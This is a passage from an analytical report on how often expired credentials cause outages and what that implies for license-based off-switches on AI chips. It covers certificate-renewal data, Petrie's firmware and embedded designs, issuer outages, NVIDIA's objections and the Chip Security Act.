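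Repairs also depend on having staff who can find the cause, and finding it took O2 about 12 hours. A clear error message can shorten the search. The Microsoft administrator's message identified the exact certificate, while the Chromecast message led owners to look for a firmware problem. Mozilla found the cause quickly but still lost time because staff were unsure which update channel reached which users, and because its outside testers were hard to contact at the weekend.

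The last part of the repair is restarting without overloading the system. In October 2025, a configuration mistake disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud service for almost nine hours. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) says the recovery was deliberately gradual so that returning services would not overload the network. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes a separate outage, on November 12, 2026, to a hidden Windows defect that made email gateway servers stop responding under heavy traffic. As servers failed, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which presumably put more strain on the others.

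Firefox avoids this kind of surge in normal use because browsers check for Normandy updates at different times over a six-hour period. If every browser checked in the same minute, the servers would receive requests at 360 times the normal rate. Licensed chips restarting after a power cut could cause a similar surge at their issuer. If each chip waited a random time of up to an hour before sending its request, the rate would be only six times normal, but the average chip would wait an extra half hour.

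## How often credentials lapse and how many devices stop together

Famous outages can show that large, well-funded companies let credentials lapse, but not how often, because harmless lapses and on-time renewals rarely make the news. Measuring the frequency requires a denominator, such as the number of severe outages from all causes or the number of renewals that came due.

### Expired credentials among severe cloud outages

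An expired authentication certificate took down Microsoft Teams in February 2020. According to CIO Dive, Microsoft began installing a new one within an hour and needed about five more hours to finish. People who knew Teams only from the news might think expired certificates were one of its main problems.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath, gives a different impression. It covers 152 severe Teams incidents for which engineers had written a complete review. Satarin's 2023 slide presentation of the paper lists the causes. Code bugs caused 27 percent of the incidents, and failures in other services that Teams depends on caused 16.4 percent. Authentication failures were the smallest group, at 4.6 percent, or seven incidents.

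Seven incidents are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 152 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 percent. The sample was not random, because the researchers excluded about 35 percent of incidents for lack of a complete review. Authentication can also fail for reasons other than expiry, so the share due to expired certificates may be well below 4.6 percent. But the researchers may have classified some expired-certificate incidents under another heading, such as configuration bugs.

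Larger collections of outage reports have the same problem with categories. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace. Its failure categories include configuration errors, service dependencies and software bugs, and an expired certificate could fit under any of these. Companies also don't always give a cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) excludes Amazon's cloud service from its analysis of causes because Amazon specified one for only 2.1 percent of events. Somebody would have to reread the reports one by one to find the share of outages caused by expired credentials.

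A very large outage can also happen while every certificate is valid. On November 12, 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost email and other services for almost 24 hours (16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day), according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A hidden Windows defect, introduced when Microsoft updated its gateway servers in July, caused the outage. The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but only on older and weaker hardware that was less prone to the fault.

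According to Microsoft's final report, three conditions triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. More than 80 percent of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. Like the certificate in Ericsson's switches, the defect did no harm for months and then affected many servers at once. Managing renewals perfectly would not have prevented the outage. Data centers already face outages of this kind, so only the downtime that a license requirement would add counts against it.

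### Late renewals on the web

Websites provide a far larger sample. Major browsers require proof that an issuer has recorded each new website certificate in public Certificate Transparency logs, so anyone can see when a replacement appeared.

CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* uses these logs to examine 316.6 million certificates that expired in May 2026. CertObserver searched for later certificates covering exactly the same list of website names. Renewal was most common about a month before expiry, but 3.9 million certificates, or 1.2 percent, got their first matching replacement in the five days after expiry. Another 1.7 percent got one in the last three days before expiry.

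| Lifetime of the certificate | Share of all certificates | Renewed only after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 days | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| 360–398 days | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 101–200 days | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0–7 days | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Certificates with lifetimes of 101–200 or 360–398 days make up 13 percent of the total but 64 percent of the late renewals. Owners of short-lived certificates are more likely to renew them automatically, which probably explains much of the difference.

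A late renewal does not prove that a website failed, because the owner may have switched to another certificate beforehand or stopped using the site for a while. A site can also fail despite an on-time renewal, because the logs record when an issuer created a certificate, not when anyone installed it. CertObserver found no matching renewal for 27.7 percent of the certificates. Many of their owners may have changed the list of names on the certificate, and others presumably closed their sites. Excluding these certificates raises the late share from 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

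These figures support the claim that lapses are common, but they don't show who lets credentials lapse. A hobbyist's blog counts the same in the logs as a bank's login page. A company with engineers on duty at all hours may let credentials lapse much less often than average, but the data don't show how much less.

An earlier study seems to show a much higher rate. In *Measurement and Analysis of Automated Certificate Reissuance*, Omolola, Roberts and colleagues examined the 1.03 billion logged certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued by May 2020. For roughly 10 percent of the sets of website names, the typical time from one certificate's issuance to the next was longer than the 90 days each certificate lasted, so these owners usually renewed after expiry.

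The 10 percent and 0.4 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that late renewals have become less common. Omolola and colleagues counted sets of names, while CertObserver counted certificates. A neglected site that gets a new certificate twice a year has the same weight in the first study as a site that renews every 60 days, but it contributes far fewer certificates to the second. CertObserver also stopped checking five days after expiry, so it would miss a site that went without a certificate for three months.

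### Why surveys by certificate companies say little

The most alarming figures come from companies that sell certificate management. DigiCert (2026) reported on a survey of 1,001 IT and security decision makers in the United States, Britain and Australia, conducted by the polling firm Propeller Insights. Forty percent said they had experienced downtime because of mismanaged certificates.

DigiCert benefits if companies worry about expired certificates, but the more basic problem is that its survey counts organizations with at least one failure, and large organizations have many chances to fail. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing downtime in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. A failure rate of 0.05 percent per certificate could therefore produce nearly the same headline figure as DigiCert's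 survey. The survey also counts five minutes of downtime on a test server the same as a company-wide loss of email for a day.

BetaNews' *80 percent of digital certificates vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks* reports a study's claim that up to 25 percent of certificates are expired at any given time, which seems to contradict CertObserver. AppViewX, which sells software for managing digital identities, sponsored the study.

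A count of expired certificates at one moment includes every years-old certificate that a forgotten device still presents. Sites that renew a few days late hardly affect the count. If 6 percent of one-year certificates lapsed and each lapse lasted the full five days, fewer than one in a thousand would be expired at any moment. Most of the 25 percent must therefore be certificates that their owners replaced very late or never. Many may belong to equipment that nobody uses, so the figure doesn't show how often working services fail.

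### Renewing a certificate without installing it

Even a certificate renewed on time can cause an outage. On September 22, 2025, the customer-service software company Zendesk had a valid new certificate, but some of its mail servers were still using the old one. According to Zendesk (2025), an older system had created the new certificate before September 21, but it was never properly copied to the newer system that supplied certificates to the servers.

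Zendesk failed to process incoming email for customers on three groups of servers from 03:59 to 12:44 UTC. At 07:13, more than three hours after the failure began, it told customers that it was investigating, and at 11:40 it announced that it had found the cause. Its engineers then installed the new certificate, restarted the system on all the servers and checked each one.

CertObserver's method would count Zendesk's renewal as on time, and an alarm that monitored only the older system would not have gone off. Zendesk promised to set up alerts for certificates close to expiry, but these will help only if they check the certificate that each server presents.

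The business software company ServiceNow knew that a root certificate was about to expire and tried to replace it, but the attempt failed. Mike Hicks recounts in *ServiceNow, Microsoft & Workday Outages, Explained* that about 600 customers reportedly had problems. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes a misconfiguration in a Microsoft email service that replaced a working certificate with an earlier, invalid one.

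A new certificate can also fail even when it is installed correctly. In late 2025, Let's Encrypt began to favor certificates based on a more compact type of key. APNIC's *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026) describes how this reasonable change contributed to some users' software being unable to validate certificates.

In the loss formula, *λ* should therefore count every renewal that fails to reach the verifier in usable form, not only forgotten ones. Public logs cannot measure this larger number.

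### The move to 47-day certificates

Website owners will soon have to renew their certificates far more often, because in April 2025 the issuers and browser makers that jointly write the rules voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favor, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted were in favor.

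The limit falls in steps, each applying to certificates issued on or after its start date. The dates come from Richard Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates*.

| Start date | Maximum lifetime | Minimum renewals per year, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

The ballot's main purpose is security. The information in a certificate becomes less reliable with age, for example when a domain changes hands, and according to the ballot, revocation services don't adequately protect users before the certificate expires. The ballot mentions better automation only as a side benefit, with the caveat that automation "is not a panacea".

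Whether the change causes more outages depends on how owners respond. At the 6 percent late rate for one-year certificates, a site now renews late about once in 17 years. If its owner kept the same habits with eight renewals a year, the site would renew late about once in two years. If automation cut the late rate to 0.4 percent, a site with eight renewals a year would renew late about once in 31 years.

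The 0.4 percent figure may partly reflect who uses 90-day certificates rather than what automation achieves, because owners who choose them today may be more skilled or more careful than those who will have to use 47-day certificates in 2029. The certificates lasting 101–200 days give reason for concern, because their late rate was as high as that of one-year certificates even though they came up for renewal at least twice as often. That group may not be typical, though, since CertObserver's figures imply that GoDaddy issued nearly half of it. All of those certificates were also issued before the 200-day limit took effect, and the longest-lived certificates issued under the limit did not start to expire until October 2026.

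Automation can also stop working for weeks without anyone noticing, even at a company that issues certificates. Certainly, one such company, has to run public test websites, including one that shows what a valid certificate looks like. On June 8, 2026, the certificates on two of these sites expired, and visitors saw expired certificates for 23 days. In *Certainly*, an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, djeffery (2026) blames a change in outside software that the company used to obtain the certificates. A mistake in the monitoring settings had suppressed the alert. The harm was small because only test sites failed.

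Software that renews on schedule may not help when a certificate needs replacing early. On February 29, 2020, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke about three million certificates on March 5 because of a bug in its checks. Omolola and colleagues followed 98,652 affected sets of website names that had been getting new certificates at regular intervals. At least 28 percent got a replacement outside their usual schedule within a week. Replacement was slower after Heartbleed, a serious 2014 security flaw, when it took more than a week for 10 percent of vulnerable servers to get new certificates. Most of the sites in the 2020 study still seem to have waited for their usual date, and Let's Encrypt called off the mass revocation.

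Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to deal with a problem at the issuer, such as the halt at Let's Encrypt on May 8, 2026 (mySites.guru, 2026).

### When the spares fail too

In the rates so far, each renewal counts as a separate event, but Premise 3 concerns common-cause failures, in which one fault stops the spares as well.

Suppose a company has two data centers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. If one failure in ten instead comes from a cause that the two centers share, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high. Adding a third data center exposed to the same cause lowers the chance of losing all of them only from about 0.11 to 0.10 percent, whereas it would make a complete loss almost impossible if all failures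 were independent.

O2 and SoftBank lost service within minutes of each other because their software contained the same end date. In April 2023, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, had a global outage lasting several hours. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, blamed an "expired ground station cert", according to DatacenterDynamics. Ground stations connect the satellites to the rest of the internet, so working satellites could not keep the service running without them. Musk said SpaceX was looking for "other single-point vulnerabilities", which suggests it had not identified this one before the outage.

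A month later, a root certificate expired in some Cisco routers. Cisco says it expired at 06:57 UTC on May 9, 2023, and lists five affected vEdge models. The vEdge 5000 and some related products were not affected. An office that used one vEdge 1000 as a backup for another could therefore have lost both, while a vEdge 5000 would have been a useful backup.

Some of Cisco's routers kept running after the certificate expired. IT World Canada's *Cisco warns vEdge users of possible service disruption due to expired certificate* reports that Cisco told customers not to restart the routers or change certain settings until it had released updates, because doing so could cut off service completely. Engineers often try a restart first, which here could have turned a partial fault into a total one, as could a local power cut.

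Microsoft's cloud service Azure had a related failure on February 29, 2012, although no certificate had expired. When a new virtual machine started, its software tried to create a certificate meant to last a year. The software calculated the end date by adding one to the year, which gave February 29, 2013, a date that does not exist. It could not create the certificate, so the virtual machine failed to start. After repeated failures, Azure's management system treated the physical server as broken and tried to move its virtual machines to other servers. This works well when one server breaks, but here it spread the failure, because starting the virtual machines on healthy servers triggered the same error and made those servers look broken too.

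These cases show that shared credentials and shared date-handling code can stop many units together, including at companies with ample money and expertise. They are not enough to estimate a yearly probability, because nobody appears to have counted all the products whose units share an end date, including those whose dates pass without trouble, as the first Secure Boot dates did in June 2026.

CertObserver's data contain one sign that late renewals cluster. Of the certificates that lasted a week or less, 218,447 were renewed late, and almost all of these were one-day certificates that GlobalSign had issued for a single security product. The late renewals may be harmless if the product requests certificates only when it needs them. Even so, a calculation should not treat them as hundreds of thousands of separate mistakes.

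### An example with 100,000 devices

Consider 100,000 devices that each need a new license every month and have no reserve. Suppose that one renewal in 10,000 fails, affecting one device at a time, and that each repair takes 12 hours. The expected loss per year is

100,000 × 12 × 1/10,000 × 12 hours = 1,440 device-hours.

A shared fault that stops all 100,000 devices for 23 hours would cause 2.3 million device-hours of downtime. If such a fault has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it adds 23,000 device-hours to the expected yearly loss, about 16 times as much as the separate failures. The total is then about 24,400 device-hours, or roughly 15 minutes per device per year.

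In 99 years out of 100, the devices would lose only about 1,440 hours between them, and in the remaining year their owners would have no computing for almost a day, so no single year would match that average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one total stop would be just under 10 percent.

All the inputs are assumptions. The 23 hours is taken from the length of O2's outage, but the 12-hour repair and the 1 percent chance are round numbers. The 1 percent has the least evidence behind it and strongly affects the result. A total stop would have to happen less often than about once in 1,600 years for its expected loss to be smaller than that of the separate failures.

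The assumed rate of separate failures, one in 10,000, may be too low. The late-renewal rate for 90-day web certificates is 0.4 percent, 40 times higher. At that rate, separate failures would cause a loss of 57,600 device-hours a year, more than twice the expected loss from the shared fault. An operator with the web's failure rate would gain more from improving routine renewals than from halving the chance of a total stop.

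The calculation also assumes that each device works alone. In the original example, 120 renewals a year fail. If the devices worked in groups of 1,000 and no group could run without all its members, each failure would idle 1,000 devices for 12 hours, and the yearly loss would rise from 1,440 to 1.44 million device-hours. Spares would help, because only one device in the group has lost its license. If the operator could swap in a spare within half an hour, the loss would fall to 60,000 device-hours.

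## What the outages imply for AI chip licenses

Premise 5 of the reliability argument is that AI chip licenses would share the features behind these outages. James Petrie has published two designs detailed enough to check this premise against. Manufacturers could add the 2024 design to existing chips through a firmware update, while the 2025 design would need new chips. Either design would stop an honest owner's chips if licenses failed to arrive, but they differ in how long a chip can go without a new license and in how a mistake could be fixed.

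### The firmware design

In the firmware design from the first section, a chip counts down signed licenses and halts when it has none left. Petrie's design relies on security features that are already fairly common: the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, rejects versions older than a set minimum, and has some memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 chip has all three. Petrie estimates that a robust version would take about six months to develop.

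Parts of the design would prevent failures like those in earlier sections. Because the chip counts cycles instead of checking the calendar, neither a misread date nor a dead clock battery can make a license look expired. A chip whose license runs out still starts, reports that it has no license and accepts a new one, whereas the Oculus software could not download its own patch. Staff would also learn the cause from the chip's error message, while O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find the cause of their outage. The chip can store several licenses, so a renewal can arrive before the current license runs out.

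Restarts are a weak point, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. To keep it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the owner cannot. Otherwise the owner could copy the memory's contents, use up the license and then restore them. The example license lasts 7.7 days, so a restart at a random moment wastes just under four days on average. Unused licenses survive, but each restart consumes one. A chip with three in storage would halt on its fourth restart, which could come within an afternoon if a technician was tracing a fault.

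The chip also needs a permanent record of the licenses it has used. Petrie suggests keeping it in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but not restore, and notes that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one fuse and a chip had 100 of them for a five-year life, the average license would have to last at least 18 days, and longer licenses waste more licensed time at each restart.

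A safeguard against tampering could also cause a false expiry. The chip would compare several usage meters, and if they disagreed, it might discard the rest of its license. A broken meter would have the same effect, much as a failed health check was enough to restart Ericsson's switches. A chip with spare licenses would lose only some of its allowance, but if the meter stayed broken, the chip would soon use up the spares too.

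### The embedded design

A skilled attacker might defeat the firmware design by physically tampering with the one part of the chip that enforces it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of an H100.

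Every block goes through the same steps:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner normally passes to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for each operation and stops working at zero.

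The random number prevents an owner from using a license twice. It also stops them from storing licenses for use after a restart, because the block will have generated a new number by then. An owner could presumably add to a running chip's allowance early, but the chip loses that reserve when the power goes off.

An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks, but an honest owner needs nearly all of them to work. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, and any failure ruins the chip's calculations. A chip with 1,000 blocks then has about a 0.1 percent chance of failing this way each year, and a chip with 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but answers that chipmakers already have ways to test such components. That answer is reasonable for random defects, since every chip contains billions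 of transistors that have to work. A design error would be more serious because it would affect every chip of that model, and a software update could not change the circuit.

Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that no single weakness unlocks the chip. The chip can then run without new licenses only as long as its shortest-lived block can. One variant would accept a new license each month, but the chip would still need licenses every day if its other blocks did.

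Another variant uses up one bit of permanent memory with each license. Petrie allows 2,000 bits for five years of daily licenses, which leaves about 175 for extra requests, or 35 restarts a year. A block with no bits left would have to repeat an old number, which defeats the check, or stop working permanently. The chip would then have a built-in end of life, similar to the Chromecast's ten-year certificate, but frequent restarts would make it come sooner.

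### A 24-hour outage at the issuer

Suppose the issuer for 100,000 chips goes down for a day. The chips run constantly, their licenses end at evenly spaced times, and each chip requests a new license only when the old one runs out. If a license lasts *L* hours and the outage lasts *T* hours, the average chip loses

- *T*² / 2*L* hours when *L* is at least as long as *T*;
- *T* − *L*/2 hours when *L* is shorter.

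In the first case, licenses expire during the outage on a share *T*/*L* of the chips, and each of those chips has no license for half the outage on average. In the second case, every chip's license expires, after *L*/2 hours on average, and the chip has no license for the rest of the outage.

| License | Chips stopped by the end of the outage | Chip-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed at expiry | 3.3% | 40,000 |
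| 7.7 days, renewed at expiry | 13% | 156,000 |
| 12 hours, renewed at expiry | 100% | 1.8 million |
| 30 days, renewed three days early | None | None |

The 12-hour figure comes from a footnote in the Petrie paper on embedded blocks. The footnote assumes two licenses per block per day to show that the random numbers will almost never repeat. The paper recommends licenses that last for days, so the 12-hour row is a pessimistic case.

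The loss from an outage grows faster than the outage's length. If 30-day licenses are renewed at expiry, the average chip loses 2.5 seconds of use in a one-hour outage, and four times as much in a two-day outage as in a one-day outage. Renewing three days early prevents any loss from outages shorter than three days. It also gives the owner time to act, if a failed renewal sets off an alarm on the first day.

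None of this helps against a false expiry that affects every chip. If the manufacturer released firmware that rejected valid signatures, all 100,000 chips could stop as soon as they installed it, even with weeks of unused licenses in storage. A one-day stoppage would lose 2.4 million chip-hours. As with Microsoft's piracy check in 2007, the remedy is to avoid wrong answers or limit how many devices act on them. For example, an operator could install new firmware on a few chips first.

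Evenly spaced end dates can also be the wrong choice for a large job. If 10,000 chips are training one model on 30-day licenses that expire at evenly spaced times, one license expires every 4.3 minutes, so the job loses its first chip within five minutes of the issuer going down. If the job has no spares and needs every chip, a day-long outage wastes nearly the whole day, or about 240,000 chip-hours.

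If all 10,000 licenses ended at the same moment instead, that moment would have only a 1 in 30 chance of falling within the outage, and the expected loss would be 4,000 chip-hours. Alternatively, the operator could keep the staggered dates and hold 4 percent of its chips as licensed spares, which would cover the about 333 licenses that expire during the day. An issuer should therefore stagger end dates across jobs and let each operator choose the dates within a job.

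### After a power cut

A site-wide power cut affects the two designs differently. Under the firmware design, each chip that has a stored license loads it and carries on without contacting anyone. But the chips then all start fresh licenses at the same time. If they are the same model and their speeds match to within 1 percent, the licenses will run out 7.7 days later, within about two hours of each other. A power cut can therefore undo the staggering of expiry times, though the issuer could restore it by varying the size of the next licenses.

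Under the embedded design, every block starts at zero and needs a reply from the issuer. A site with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would need 10 million licenses before it could work normally. If licenses last 12 hours, the site usually needs about 230 licenses per second. If every block requested one within the first minute, the rate would be about 167,000 per second, or 720 times the usual rate.

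An issuer that served a million chips would already sign about 23,000 licenses per second, and the site's requests would raise its load to roughly eight times normal. Switching to three-day licenses would cut the everyday load to about 3,900 per second but leave the burst as large as before, so the peak would be about 44 times normal. An issuer that had bought equipment to suit its everyday load would then be less prepared for the burst.

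Signing capacity is a more likely bottleneck than data transfer, since each chip needs only around 10 kilobytes. Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, which sign without revealing the key, so the issuer could not copy the key to rented servers for a busy hour. With 12-hour licenses and twice the capacity it normally needs, the issuer could clear the queue from a single site's restart in about seven minutes. After a regional blackout that restarted 200,000 chips, clearing the queue would take about two hours, assuming the rush did not crash the issuer's systems.

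Losing power and the network together, as might happen in a storm, is more serious. Chips under the firmware design could run on stored licenses, but embedded blocks would do nothing until the network returned or somebody carried their random numbers to the issuer and brought back the replies. If the power failed again before then, the blocks would generate new numbers and the replies would be useless.

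### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut cables

The embedded design's paper includes its own table of failures outside the chip. In simplified form:

| Failure | Effect | Petrie's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys | Chips stop permanently | Backups in several places, hardware security modules, guarded sites |
| An attacker steals a signing key | The thief can issue unlimited licenses | Several parties must sign together, different keys for different batches of chips |
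| The connection to the issuer fails | No new licenses arrive | Licenses that last for days, satellite links, carrying storage devices by hand |

No outage in the earlier sections was permanent. Even the Chromecasts recovered, because Google could send them new firmware. In the embedded design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so no one can set them wrongly or replace them after manufacture. If the matching private keys were lost, an honest owner's chips would run until they used up their allowance and then never work again. In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with a signed update.

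Each backup of a key protects against its destruction but is also another copy that could be stolen. Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the damage from either. With ten keys for a million chips, losing one would disable 100,000 chips, and an operator that had bought from several batches would keep most of its capacity.

Splitting signing authority among several parties can improve or reduce reliability, depending on how many must sign. Suppose three authorities are each unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently. If all three must sign, no licenses are available about 3 percent of the time. If any two are enough, that drops to about 0.03 percent. The firmware paper mentions a two-thirds rule as an option to protect against a stolen key. The rule would also be one of the cheapest ways to prevent outages, although three authorities running the same signing software could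 still fail together.

### Repairs that a license would rule out

Many past outages ended for at least some users when someone bypassed the check. RIPE NCC, Cloudflare, and some owners of Rift headsets and Chromecasts did this.

A chip license has to block all of these repairs, because a smuggler could use them as easily as an honest owner. It also has to block SoftBank's successful repair, which was to reinstall the previous version of its software. The firmware design bans old firmware so that an owner cannot return to a version without the license check. If the newest version has a defect, the owner may have to wait for the manufacturer to sign a newer one. The manufacturer could let owners reinstall the previous version by waiting a few weeks before raising the minimum version, but any security flaw in the old version would remain exploitable during that time. Repairs could therefore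 take longer than in comparable past cases, and most would depend on the issuer or the manufacturer.

On the other hand, a license scheme would avoid one cause of O2's outage, the hidden certificate. Everyone involved would know that a chip had a license, how much of it remained and whom to call if a renewal failed. A single organization would issue the licenses and could rehearse an outage. An operator's software could track the remaining allowance on every chip and raise an alarm when, say, ten days were left. Petrie adds, citing earlier work, that large companies own most AI chips and can handle the reporting. Size alone is weak protection, since Microsoft, Google and Ericsson have all had similar outages, but large companies can at least afford to automate and test renewals.

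An issuer would also attract attackers. They could idle a rival company's or country's data centers by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic, as attackers did to Ubisoft's. The attack would have to last longer than the chips' reserve, which is a good reason to make the reserve at least several days.

The other large difference is that a chip regulator is supposed to withhold licenses deliberately in some cases, whereas Ericsson never meant to shut down O2's network. The regulator might withhold a license wrongly because of a mistaken report of smuggling, a missed form or a political dispute, and the chip would halt just as it would for a real smuggler. Expired-certificate outages provide no evidence of how often regulators would make such errors, and an appeal may take longer than a technical repair. A regulator could limit the damage by continuing to license disputed chips until it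 had decided the case, except in an emergency.

### The conflict over stored licenses

Stored licenses protect honest owners from late renewals, but the firmware paper lists "license stockpiling" as a possible attack, because an owner with a large supply could keep using its chips after the regulator stopped issuing licenses. To limit this, the regulator could require signed proof from each chip that it had used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

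A larger reserve of licenses keeps a chip running longer during an outage, but it also makes the regulator wait longer for the chip to stop. If a chip always has *k* unused licenses in storage and each lasts *L* days, the owner has at least *kL* days of reserve and the regulator may have to wait up to (*k* + 1)*L* days. With three spare licenses of 7.7 days each, the reserve is at least about 23 days and the wait is up to about 31. With 23 spare licenses of one day each, the reserve is still at least 23 days, but the wait is at most 24. Many short licenses are therefore better than a few long ones, although the chip may not have enough fuses to record them all.

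These limits apply to computing time, not calendar time. An owner who expected a halt could switch off half the chips and save those chips' stored licenses for later. With three spares per chip, the first half could run for up to 31 days and the second half for another 23. Total computing would not increase, but training could continue for almost eight weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licenses.

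The acceptable delay depends on what the halt is for. If smugglers have taken some chips, three extra weeks of use is a modest loss compared with years of it. Petrie also considers a more urgent case, in which a leading lab finds that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that could make biological weapons. Three weeks might then be enough to finish the model the regulator wanted to prevent.

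Making the issuer more reliable may be better than having chips store more licenses. A second issuer can distinguish an outage from a refusal, which a chip cannot do. If each license required approval from two of three authorities, honest owners would still receive licenses when one authority's servers failed, and two authorities could still stop issuance by refusing together. If outages longer than a day became very unlikely, a one-week reserve of licenses might satisfy most owners. Neither this approach nor a larger reserve would protect them against defective firmware.

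### Interrupted training and interrupted services

The loss formula counts every chip-hour equally, but the harm depends on what the chip was doing. Developers save the state of a long training run at regular intervals because hardware failures interrupt these runs. If a developer saves every hour and all 10,000 chips halt without warning, the run loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. That is far less than the 240,000 chip-hours the chips spend idle during a one-day outage. When an allowance is running down, the software can predict when it will run out and save just before then. The developer still finishes a day late and pays for idle equipment.

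A service that answers people's requests cannot catch up in the same way. If a hospital uses an AI model to sort urgent scans, an answer that arrives tomorrow may be useless. But many services can run on fewer chips. An operator with 20 percent spare capacity could lose the 13 percent of chips in the table's second row without customers noticing much. Spare capacity would not help if a fault stopped every chip, even for an hour.

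Services therefore need a long reserve more than training does, and people who want a halt worry most about training. But the same chips can do both, and the firmware design only turns a chip on or off. The embedded paper suggests that future licenses might permit only particular model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A regulator could then give long licenses for running an approved model and short ones for training. This would ease the conflict over reserves, but the verifier's check would be harder and could go wrong in more ways. A routine update to an approved model, for example, would change its weights and could stop the service until the issuer approved the new version.

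### Supporters and opponents

Petrie credits the idea of offline licensing to Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and to Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Both groups surveyed several ways to govern chips through hardware, while Petrie worked out a specific design. The proposals are partly meant to benefit the industry. The RAND report's title refers to exempting certain chips from export controls, and Petrie argues that licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom those controls would otherwise exclude.

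These supporters have considered denial of service. One stated goal of the embedded design is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate computing, and the firmware paper's first objective is for the mechanism to be unobtrusive to approved owners. But the papers give far more space to people who want to run chips without permission, and neither estimates how often honest owners would lose service.

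The best-known objection comes from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in shutdown mechanisms create "single points of failure" and would help hackers. It calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". NVIDIA published the statement in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The company therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but that does not make its argument wrong.

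The outages support part of NVIDIA's statement. One issuer or one faulty verifier could stop a very large number of chips, and a public key built into a circuit is permanent in the sense NVIDIA means. Other parts apply less well to licenses. The statement is mainly about controls that somebody could use without the owner's knowledge and consent, whereas owners would know about a license and renew it themselves. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American scheme that gave the government access to encrypted messages. That scheme provides little evidence about how often a legitimate renewal would fail.

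The statement also points out that the company's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Requiring licenses for all of them would be reckless, but Petrie's proposals target the chips that train and run large AI models, and a regulator could exempt medical and safety equipment. That exemption would not protect a hospital that depends on a model running in someone else's data center.

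In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed rules for tracking chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. He also says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association's statement was about tracking, but it would probably object more strongly to operating licenses, which are just as untested at this scale and can stop a chip.

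### The Chip Security Act

That bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to show where exported chips are, but it would not make them stop working without a license. The 2025 Senate text would have required chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

A House committee later approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). This version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably detect whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The department could choose inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the schedule could move chips before the inspectors came. The strictest option, according to Newsroom America, would have the chip send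 signals that reveal its location.

If a location server went down for a day, the government would have a gap in its records, but honest owners' chips would keep computing, whereas a missed license renewal could stop them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would still give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. That is a reason to test the features carefully, but it is a separate risk from a missed renewal. Nvidia is also introducing some tracking itself. It announced on November 30, 2026, that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

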